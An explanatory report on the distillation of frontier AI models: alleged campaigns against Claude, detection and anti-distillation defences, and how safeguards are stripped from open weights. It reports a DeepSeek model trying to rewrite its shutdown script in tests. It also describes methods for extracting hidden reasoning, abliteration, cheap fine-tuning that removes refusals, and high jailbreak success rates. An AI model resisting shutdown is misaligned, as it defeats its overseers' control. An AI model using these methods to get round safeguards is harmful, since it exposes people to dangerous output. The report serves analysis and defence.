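These results are more consistent with the 2023 paper than one might expect, because Gudibande and colleagues had also found that imitation works when the training data contain many examples of the skill being tested. Training on a mixed set of answers will probably not produce a general rival to ChatGPT, but training on millions of programming examples has a much better chance of producing a model that programs well.

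### The campaigns against Claude

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Because Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, the companies used proxy resellers, which resell access to a hosted model and hide the user's identity. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

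By Anthropic's count, MiniMax, a Shanghai company, had over 13 million of the exchanges. It concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming task by itself. Moonshot had over 3.4 million, on coding, data analysis and the use of software tools, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's traces. DeepSeek had just over 150,000. Besides using Claude for grading, it had Claude rewrite politically sensitive questions in forms that Chinese censors would accept, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from such topics.

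Anthropic bases these attributions on internet addresses, technical data attached to requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched the Moonshot requests to the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic has further evidence against MiniMax because it was watching that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

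Outsiders cannot check any of this, because Anthropic holds the logs. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and used the same announcement to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Still, it would be taking a risk if it invented claims that name companies and describe their staff's accounts. The evidence is weaker on the purpose of the exchanges, because the logs record what was asked, but only the customer knows which answers went into training. A laboratory could generate 150,000 exchanges by using Claude to grade its own model on a few large tests, so that number alone is weak evidence that DeepSeek trained on the answers. Thirteen million exchanges about one skill are much harder to explain as testing.

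Anthropic soon reported larger numbers. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, the largest of which was Alibaba's. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, from more than 3,500 accounts, with a peak of nearly 3 million in a day. If all the accounts were active that day, each averaged one request about every 100 seconds over the 24 hours. That rate is high for a person but normal for a programmer's automated assistant, which may be why individual accounts were hard to spot.

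ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) adds Xiaomi and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) to the list of accused companies. It reports that some copiers bought transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers. Others passed their own customers' requests to Claude without telling them, so the customers thought the Chinese model had answered, while the company collected real questions paired with Claude's replies. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) added that Zhipu had distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models. If this is true, some of the hacking ability that made Z.ai hold back GLM-5.3 for two weeks may have come from its American competitors.

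### What the answers would cost

The price of all this can be estimated roughly. Assume that each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, at $15 per million tokens, which is what Anthropic charged in 2025 for text written by its mid-range Claude Sonnet models:

13,000,000 × 2,000 = 26 billion tokens

26,000 million × $15 per million = $390,000

The same assumptions give the following sums for the other campaigns.

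| Company | Exchanges | Tokens at 2,000 each | Cost at $15 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | $4,500 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | $102,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 26 billion | $390,000 |
| Alibaba | 151 million | 302 billion | $4.5 million |

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. Coding requests often include long files, and an extra 20,000 tokens of input per request, at $3 per million, would add $780,000 to MiniMax's bill. But the copiers may have paid less than the list price. American officials say that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. A heavily used subscription costs less per token than the API.

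Even the high estimate for MiniMax is far below the reported $78 million computing cost of GPT-4. But this comparison makes distillation look cheaper than it is, because the copier also has to pay for a base model, computers to train the student and staff to filter the data. A company without a good base model would end up with something closer to Alpaca.

### What Chinese documents show

Much distillation in China is done openly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026). In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba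 researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because an American model has to answer a difficult question only once, and a Chinese team can then train on the answer as often as it likes. This matters to companies that can't buy enough advanced chips. Reuters found that companies now develop software to automate the process and employ specialists to prepare the data. It also found that Beijing encourages distillation as a way to bring AI cheaply into factories, though the government documents don't tell companies to distil American models in particular.

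An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents dealt with the armed forces. According to *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026), researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army used the outputs of American models to train small, specialised models that run on local computers.

The two reviews are good evidence that distillation is common in China, and they don't rely on claims by an American AI company. They are weaker evidence about the strongest Chinese models, because a university project with 10,750 examples reveals little about how Moonshot built Kimi K3. The Shanghai researchers also warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

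### Is distillation the "core" of Chinese progress?

The strongest public claim comes from a joint cybersecurity advisory issued in September 2026 by three American agencies: the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. It accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models by extracting billions of tokens from them since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy.

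The agencies give most detail on DeepSeek. Its R1 model had caused alarm in Washington because it seemed to match OpenAI's o1 after a training run that reportedly cost about $6 million. They say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, the model on which R1 is based. The release dates make this claim hard to accept as stated. The table leaves out two of the 12, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", because OpenAI never sold models under exactly those names.

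| Month | American models on the agencies' list | DeepSeek releases |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | – |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | – |
| December 2024 | – | V3 |
| January 2025 | – | R1 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 | – |
| March 2025 | – | V3 update |
| April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | – |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | R1 update |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | – |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | V3.1 |
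| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | V3.2, experimental version |

Of the models listed, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available before R1 came out. "GPT-4 Mini" may mean GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, which would make three. None of these produces the long reasoning traces for which R1 became famous. The obvious teacher model would have been o1, which isn't listed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September 2025, well after the "mid-2025" period the agencies give.

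Read more charitably, "R1 and V3" includes the later updates. The R1 update of May 2025 could have drawn on Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews, and later versions of V3 could have drawn on nearly everything in the table. The list would then support the claim that DeepSeek distilled American models during 2025, but it wouldn't explain the original R1, the model that made people ask how DeepSeek had caught up.

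Other evidence about that first version comes from Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, an article in favour of sanctions. It reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. OpenAI later told a committee of Congress that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models for distillation. DeepSeek disputes part of this. During peer review of the company's paper on R1, which Nature published in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They conceded that the web pages they had used to train the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Both accounts could be true if DeepSeek used the outputs for something other than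 R1's reasoning.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. The figure is incomplete, since DeepSeek's technical report for V3 says that it covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research. But distilled data are cheap, as the estimate for MiniMax shows, so including the price of the answers would probably not change the total much. DeepSeek may have saved the far greater cost of finding out how to produce such answers.

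The charge against Moonshot is more specific, and the dates fit better. The agencies write that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which launched in July 2026. Anthropic separately reported that one distillation case had involved its Fable or Mythos models, but didn't name the company in its overview. The agencies' list of Moonshot's teacher models also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can use without a fraudulent account. Its inclusion suggests that the agencies listed every American model they found in the evidence without assessing how much each one mattered.

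The agencies' case for the word "core" is also weak. They argue that the scale and sophistication of the campaigns show how much the companies depend on them, but scale shows only that the companies find the data worth having. On the assumptions above, MiniMax's 26 billion tokens would come to less than 0.2 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. That fraction understates their value, since a token of expert working late in training improves a model more than a token of ordinary web text. It still shows that most of what a student model learns comes from other sources.

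An American official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But AsiaOne reports that two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. When American officials questioned their Chinese counterparts in Chengdu in July, the Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

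Independent estimates are vague. According to Just Security's summary, the Brookings Institution thinks large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese laboratories get close to American performance with much less computing power. The Just Security article argues for punishing the companies but accepts that the gain from any one campaign is difficult to measure from outside. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, but this doesn't settle the matter, because we would expect such a lag whether Chinese companies learned from American answers or just had few chips. According to the same article, China has 14 per cent of the world's advanced AI computing, against 74 per cent for the United States.

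Distillation is more likely to be an important supplement to Chinese progress than its core. It probably saved the Chinese companies months of work on particular skills, especially agentic coding, but they built the base models and did much of the engineering themselves. A proper test would train the same model twice, with and without the American models' answers, and only the companies could run it. American developers have made distillation much harder during the autumn of 2026, which provides the next best test. If distillation is the core of Chinese progress, the gap of about three months between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the leading hosted models should widen noticeably during 2027.

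## How developers detect and weaken distillation

A company distilling a chatbot wants good answers from it, just as paying customers do, so developers can't stop distillation simply by making the product worse. Instead, they mostly try to tell copiers from customers, or hold back the parts of an answer that customers need least. OpenAI and Anthropic each combine several defences, because a determined copier can get around any one of them.

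### Classifiers and false alarms

A traffic classifier is a program that estimates how likely a request is to be part of a distillation campaign. In February 2026 Anthropic said its classifiers detect patterns such as a huge volume of requests on a few subjects, highly repetitive wording, and content that would make valuable training data. Other Anthropic classifiers detect attempts to draw out Claude's step-by-step reasoning. Running classifiers on all traffic takes some computing power, but false alarms are a bigger problem because distillation is rare compared with ordinary use.

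Suppose a developer receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are for distillation. Its classifier catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest.

True alarms: 1,000 × 0.9 = 900

False alarms: 9,999,000 × 0.001 = 9,999

Share of alarms that are true: 900 / (900 + 9,999) ≈ 8 per cent

More than nine in ten flagged requests come from innocent customers, although the classifier wrongly flags only one innocent request in a thousand. That share depends heavily on how common distillation is.

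| Distillation requests per 10 million | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,900 | 90% |

A developer rarely knows which row of the table describes its situation. Anthropic counted nearly 3 million requests from Alibaba on the busiest day of that campaign, so on some days the share may be far higher than the first row's.

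The harm from a false alarm depends on how the developer responds. An innocent customer loses a few seconds if the developer refuses a single request, but a small company whose account is closed may lose the service its product runs on. An 8 per cent chance of guilt is far too low to justify closing an account.

### Evidence from whole accounts

Developers get much better evidence by counting alarms per account. An innocent account that sends 1,000 requests causes one false alarm on average and, if the alarms are independent, has less than a one in a million chance of causing ten. An account that sends the same number only to distil causes about 900. In practice, though, false alarms cluster. A company that sells maths tutoring asks for worked solutions all day and might set off the classifier hundreds of times, so somebody still has to find out who the customer is.

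Copiers can stay under any threshold by spreading their requests across many accounts. The three campaigns that Anthropic reported in February averaged about 670 exchanges per account. Developers therefore also look for links between accounts. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Once a developer has linked the accounts, it can count their alarms together. If each account sends ten requests, a hundred innocent accounts cause about one alarm in total, while a hundred distilling accounts cause about 900.

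Linking accounts works less well when a reseller gives each one its own payment card and internet address. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, the types that copiers had exploited most often. The tighter checks presumably slow down some real students and founders.

### Hiding the reasoning

A developer can also limit what every customer is able to copy. OpenAI and Anthropic do this by showing only a summary of the reasoning trace. According to 许's article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Anthropic measured the effect by training one student model on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summarised ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the first model solved 80.4 per cent and the second 71.8 per cent.

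This agrees with OpenAI's finding that exact traces make better training material. But a model that solves 71.8 per cent of these problems can still program well, so summaries are still quite useful to a copier, even one that doesn't try to rebuild the full traces from them.

Hiding reasoning traces also hurts customers. O'Shei, a software developer, objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to supervise agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. A trace is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, and without it the customer may notice only after the agent has deleted something. The model's developer can still read the full trace but isn't watching that particular agent. This problem is serious and will grow as companies leave agents to work for longer.

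Developers have withdrawn other outputs and options that help copiers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) recounts that APIs once widely returned the probabilities of possible next tokens, which let copiers copy a model with fewer answers, and that many providers have since restricted access to these probabilities. Anthropic has also stopped letting users write the opening words of the model's reply, starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

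### Locking a conversation's history

When a program holds a long exchange with Claude, Anthropic's API returns Claude's reasoning as an encrypted block that the program cannot read. The program sends the block back with its next message so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. Copiers learned to make models reveal this hidden reasoning by altering the earlier part of such conversations.

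Anthropic responded with a rule it calls preserved thinking. The API now checks that each reasoning block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if anything has changed. Developers can choose to have the affected blocks removed instead, according to Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking*. The request then goes through, but Claude answers without its earlier reasoning and may use many more tokens to redo it.

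Many legitimate programs edit their history, for instance to shorten a long conversation or add a tool partway through. Their developers have to rewrite the code that does this or use Anthropic's replacements, some of which are still in testing. In return, requests are cheaper and faster when the history stays the same, because the API can reuse more of its earlier work. Anthropic first applied the rule to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, where it saw the most abuse. It exempted older accounts on Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, but the rule covers all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

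On several of these models, a block can be used only by the account that created it or a linked account. If Anthropic bans a copier's account, the copier therefore can't easily continue its collected conversations from a new one. The rule also protects customers' privacy if somebody leaks a conversation.

OpenAI has a similar lock. If someone edits an earlier message, its API drops the reasoning that followed. Another classifier scans the commands that a model sends to outside software for pieces of the trace. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's own test of the combined effect, simulated attackers extracted protected reasoning in 54.0 per cent of attempts on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent on GPT-6.2 Astra.

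That is a large improvement against the attacks OpenAI tried. The average is probably less informative about a copier who finds one method that works, since they would repeat it thousands of times. These defences protect only the reasoning, so a copier still receives in full the model's final answers and any scores it gives when used to grade answers.

### Bans, charges and shared warnings

Banning accounts limits how much a copier can collect from each one. 许 reports that by October Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some of them less than two hours after they started. In Alibaba's campaign, each account sent roughly one request every 100 seconds, which would yield 72 answers in two hours. If every account had been banned after two hours, the campaign would have needed about 2 million accounts to collect its 151 million exchanges, instead of the little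 more than 3,500 that Anthropic linked to it.

However, only some bans come that fast, and a copier can send requests at a higher rate. Resellers also routinely replace banned accounts. Anthropic calls their networks "hydra clusters" because losing any single account or route would not shut them down.

If blocked requests are free, a copier can keep trying variations and pay only for those that succeed. On 24 September 2026 Anthropic resumed charging for requests that its safeguards block, provided the safeguard involved wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 per cent of innocent requests. It also puts tighter usage limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning.

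OpenAI's test results give an idea of what such a charge could do. Suppose each attempt costs 3 cents, whether or not the developer blocks it. That is the price of 2,000 tokens at $15 per million.

At 54 per cent success: $0.03 / 0.54 ≈ $0.06 per trace

At 0.2 per cent success: $0.03 / 0.002 = $15 per trace

Collecting 100,000 traces would then cost $1.5 million instead of about $5,600. An honest customer who sends 100,000 requests a month would pay for at most about 100 wrongly blocked requests, or $3, and will be more annoyed by the refusals than by the charge.

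Distillers are also paying customers. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of their traffic and given up meaningful revenue. At $15 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $15 million, though the actual figure is probably lower because companies charge less for the text customers send in. This gives a developer short of money a reason to look less carefully for distillation.

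If only one company tightens its defences, copiers can move to another. Anthropic therefore shares technical indicators that help identify a campaign with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are working together on this. But sharing can't help with open-weight models, since a copier can run one on its own computers and collect as many answers as it likes, with full traces.

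### Anthropic's results in October 2026

On 12 October Anthropic announced that its new methods had cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract by a factor of 10 to 100, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report. Anthropic says the classifier that blocks these attempts works in two stages and wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 per cent of innocent requests.

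Anthropic measured both results itself and calls the evidence for the reduction early. A larger problem is that a company can count only the extraction it detects. If copiers found a method that the classifiers miss, the tokens they took would not be counted, and the defences would seem to have improved. Some copiers may also have moved to other companies' models. Still, the reduction is so large that most of it is probably real, and the changes to the API plausibly explain it.

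A 90 per cent cut in data also usually reduces what a student learns by less than 90 per cent. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier obtains, but each extra example usually helps less than the last. With 90 to 99 per cent fewer exchanges, MiniMax would still have had between 130,000 and 1.3 million, and DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples to train its small reasoning models. A large campaign could therefore still collect enough to be useful at the lower end of Anthropic's range, though at the upper end it would have to choose its questions very carefully.

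### Answers that teach a student less

Some researchers want to let customers see the reasoning but make it poor training material. Savani, Trockman and colleagues proposed the best-known method, which changes how the teacher picks each token, in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). In its simplest form the new probability of a token v is proportional to

T(v) × exp(λ × Δ(v))

Here T(v) is the teacher's normal probability for the token, Δ(v) estimates how much training on it would harm the student model, and λ sets the strength of the effect. When λ is zero, the teacher generates text as usual.

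The developer can't know which model a copier will train, so it estimates the damage on a small stand-in, called the proxy student. It first works out which small shift in the proxy's weights would make it worse at, say, maths problems, and stores a copy with that shift. For each possible token it then calculates

Δ(v) = [ln D(v) − ln P(v)] / ε

where P(v) is the original proxy's probability for the token, D(v) is the damaged copy's, and ε is the size of the shift. If the damaged copy finds a token more likely than the original does, training on that token pushes a student's weights in the harmful direction. Running two copies of a small model for every token adds to the cost of each answer.

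Suppose the teacher would write "so" with probability 0.6 or "hence" with probability 0.4, and λ × Δ is −1 for "so" and +1 for "hence". The adjusted values are 0.6 × 0.37 = 0.22 and 0.4 × 2.72 = 1.09, so the teacher writes "hence" about 83 per cent of the time. This change would hardly matter to a reader, but the effect on a student adds up over thousands of such choices.

Savani and colleagues tried this with a teacher of 7 billion weights and a student of 3 billion from a different model family. The teacher still solved 70 per cent of a set of maths problems, while training on its traces made the student worse than it had been before distillation. When they instead made the teacher's word choices more random, the student's score didn't drop that low until the teacher's own score had fallen to 20 per cent.

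The method therefore does far better than random noise, but it also makes the teacher less accurate. Libon and colleagues estimate that when the student's accuracy drops by about 40 per cent, the teacher's drops by about 20 per cent. No company could sell a flagship model with that loss of accuracy when its rivals are so close behind. Readers also notice the changes. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) shows traces with malformed fragments and sudden switches of language, sometimes followed by a correct answer. Customers cannot use such traces to check the reasoning.

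Later methods try to do less harm to the text. The one in that paper aims for fluent traces that are still poor teaching material. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites the trace after the model has finished it. The method exploits the large amount of self-talk in traces, which tells a human reader little but is hard for a student model to predict. The rewritten traces stay readable, and they made students of up to 32 billion weights perform worse. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues (2026) also consider how easily a copier could recognise altered traces and discard them.

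All these results depend on what the copier does with the traces. The original tests of antidistillation sampling assumed a copier who asks each question once and trains on the unedited answers. Libon and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same models and over 5,000 maths problems, but let the copier tidy up the collected text first. This simple step significantly raised the student's accuracy. They compare the field with earlier machine-learning defences that held up in their inventors' tests but failed once attackers adapted, and warn that a company or regulator that trusts such a method may be worse off than one with no defence.

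*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the result in its title from experiments on a student model with half a billion weights. Reinforcement learning trains the student on its own attempts, so it can correct bad habits learned from spoiled traces. Serious copiers already use it after imitation, so antidistillation sampling may raise their costs a little but probably won't stop them. Experiments with antidistillation sampling have also used small models and mostly school-level maths, so they are weak evidence of how well it would protect a frontier model that writes software.

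### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a dispute over Claude Fable 5 showed how customers react when a developer secretly makes answers worse. Anthropic had given the model visible safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* explains that when a classifier flagged a request in one of these areas, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice.

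A fourth safeguard covered requests about building frontier language models, such as work on training systems or AI chip design. Fable would still answer these requests, but less effectively. The system card, Anthropic's safety document for the model, stated that these measures would "not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic's reason was that recent models could speed up their own development, and its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

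Researchers, developers and policy experts began to object within hours of the release, according to Fortune (2026). One of their objections was that hidden degradation could distort evaluations (WinBuzzer, 2026). A scientist testing how well Fable can do AI research might publish a low score without knowing that Anthropic had caused it. An engineer might spend a week looking for a bug in her own code when the problem was Fable's deliberately weakened advice, whereas after a refusal she would have known to look elsewhere.

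By 11 June, Anthropic had backed down, telling Wired "We made the wrong tradeoff" and promising to make the safeguard visible. Willison welcomed this but thought Anthropic should drop the whole category of refusals. The system card contradicts reports by WinBuzzer and others that the hidden safeguard was a defence against distillation, since Fable's response to suspected distillation had been visible from the start. Both safeguards involve a similar tradeoff, however. If a safeguard is visible, a copier can see at once which requests trigger it and keep rewording them until one gets through. Hiding the safeguard withholds that information from the copier, but it also hides mistakes from innocent customers.

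Anthropic had used secrecy against copiers before. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, showed that the API added fake tool descriptions to some sessions, which could spoil a copier's training data.

In September, three months after the dispute, an NSA, CISA and FBI advisory on Chinese distillation recommended that developers subtly alter responses when they suspect distillation, which is close to what Anthropic had just apologised for. A copier who gets a refusal opens another account, but may train on slightly worse answers for weeks. However, if developers altered answers after a single alarm, then at the error rates in the first row of the table above, more than nine in ten of the altered answers would go to innocent customers, who would not know to complain.

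Stronger evidence about the whole account reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. Some copiers pass their own customers' requests on to Claude, so a subtly wrong answer could end up in the software of a firm that doesn't know about the distillation. The copier may be the least affected, because one who tests each program before training on it will discard many of the spoiled answers.

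## What happens to safeguards once others hold the weights

Developers can defend a chatbot against distillation only while they run it themselves. Once other people hold the weights, through an open release, a leak or a theft, only the safeguards in the model file still work, and how long they last depends on where in the file they are.

| Where the safeguard sits | Example | In a downloaded copy | How it fails |
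|---|---|---|---|
| Around the model | Filters and account checks | Absent, or easy to switch off | The new holder doesn't run it |
| In the model's trained behaviour | Refusing to help make a nerve agent | Present | A little further training or editing removes it |
| In what the model knows | Ignorance of how to make a virus more infectious | Present | The holder trains the model on the missing material or puts it in the prompt |

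The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), describes filtering training data as "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". More than 100 people from AI companies, universities and government institutes contributed to it.

In a November 2026 test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40 per cent of cases without the provider's guardrails and in 12 per cent with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Anyone who downloads the weights and runs them without guardrails gets the model with the higher rate. About a week after the test, DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for publishing its weights.

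### Why refusals are easy to remove

Refusal training comes after a model has learned most of what it knows, and uses far less data than the earlier training. It makes a refusal the most probable reply to certain requests without deleting the model's knowledge of, for example, chemistry. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier paper that compares such changes to a "wrapper" around largely unchanged abilities.

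A model's safeguards can be very easy to remove. At each layer, a model represents the text as a list of thousands of numbers. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes research that traced refusals to a single direction, or pattern, in those numbers. Someone who holds the weights can suppress this pattern without any training, a method known as abliteration. The model then stops refusing but keeps its knowledge.

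Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it. Write N(w) for the model's loss on the new training examples and R(w) for its loss on refusing harmful requests, which is low when it refuses reliably. Each training step moves the weights a small distance η in the direction that reduces N fastest, which is −∇N. The effect on refusals is roughly

change in R ≈ −η × (∇R · ∇N)

The training software does not measure R. If ∇R and ∇N point in partly opposite directions, their dot product is negative and R rises. This is likely when every new example shows the model doing what a user asked. For example, a hospital that fine-tunes a model on 10,000 discharge letters trains it on 10,000 examples of compliance and none of refusal.

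### How little it takes

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) made the best-known early measurements of how fine-tuning weakens safeguards. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's API for less than $0.20, and it then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. They also fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights on the harmless examples that Stanford had used to train Alpaca. The share of harmful requests it answered rose from 0.3 per cent to about 16 per cent.

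Those models are long out of date, but the weakness remains. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares recent open-weight models, including Qwen3.8 and Google's Gemma 4, with their predecessors, and finds that removing refusals is "not uniformly" getting harder. For nine of the ten base models in the study, other people had already published versions with the refusals removed.

Tse and colleagues point to evidence that removing safeguards increases a model's dangerous abilities more when the model is larger. Once it stops refusing, a large model may be able to provide far more harmful information than a small one.

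### Public copies without safeguards

Most people who want a model without refusals don't have to make one, because others have shared theirs. Lin and colleagues searched Hugging Face for such models by tracing which models and training data were derived from others. Among 17,104 language models, they identified 11,598 without safeguards by March 2025. They tested a random sample of 84 of these and all lacked safeguards, so probably less than about 4 per cent of the 11,598 were misidentified.

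But that count includes models that never had safeguards. The most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1, which Mistral published without any moderation, had more than 19 million downloads. So although the count is a good estimate of how many unrestricted models people could download, it is a poor measure of how often someone had removed safeguards.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts deliberately altered models on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. The company found 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of which were compressed to run on ordinary computers. It used GPT-5 to classify the candidates from their pages, so some may be misclassified.

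Production sped up towards the end of that period. It averaged about 89 original models a month until November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. Making these models had previously required some understanding of a model's internal workings, but that month a free tool reduced the work to a single command. The number of people or groups making them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

Repackaging makes these models hard to remove, even though three Hugging Face accounts produced 52 per cent of the repackaged copies. One of those accounts later disappeared, along with its 936 copies. Copies remained in other accounts and on other sites, and no single company controls all of those sites.

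Small models are the most common in the count. About 41 per cent of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a laptop or a gaming computer. Someone using an altered version of a trillion-weight model would still need an expensive server, but wouldn't need to know how to remove safeguards. Neither count measures how many people use these models or what they use them for.

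### Does a distilled model inherit its teacher's caution?

Distilled models differ because nobody has to remove safeguards that they never acquired. When Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude in February 2026, it warned that such copies were unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. In a November report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), two US committee chairmen repeated the charge that much of China's progress comes from American models, and added that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary tests may miss.

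There are good reasons to expect a copied model to be less cautious than its teacher. The copier gets none of the teacher's filters and usually discards its refusals from the training data. A copier who wants a better programmer also asks about code rather than dangerous subjects such as nerve agents, so thirteen million coding exchanges would contain very few refusals from Claude. Training on them could even weaken the student's existing tendency to refuse, as training on the hospital's letters might.

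A developer copying a chatbot through distillation could also train on the teacher model's refusals. Refusals are short and cheap to collect, and Chinese developers have their own reasons to want a model that declines some requests. So a student model's caution depends more on what its developer chooses to teach it than on distillation itself.

In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* listed security among their weaknesses. Some of the tests used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. In those tests, DeepSeek's models responded to 94 per cent of malicious requests and American models to 8 per cent, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and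 performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*.

The refusals in DeepSeek's newer V4-Pro are easy to bypass. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested the model for the research organisation FAR.AI with requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. It refused every direct request, but three kinds of jailbreak succeeded in 98 to 100 per cent of cases in every area. The quickest took 15 minutes and reused a prompt published for an earlier DeepSeek model.

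In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when the evaluators used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that required developing working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw), though these tasks didn't state a criminal purpose. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models, but less often than other Chinese ones.

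Moonshot's Kimi K3 likewise helped with attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations.

In the GLM-5.2 tests, CAISI ran the American models with their developers' outside filters switched on, as the public gets them, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers. This is a fair comparison for someone choosing between the products, but it doesn't show that the American models are more likely to refuse harmful requests without those filters, which a leaked copy of Claude would also lose. CAISI also notes that its results are a lower bound on possible misuse, since it didn't test versions with the refusals removed.

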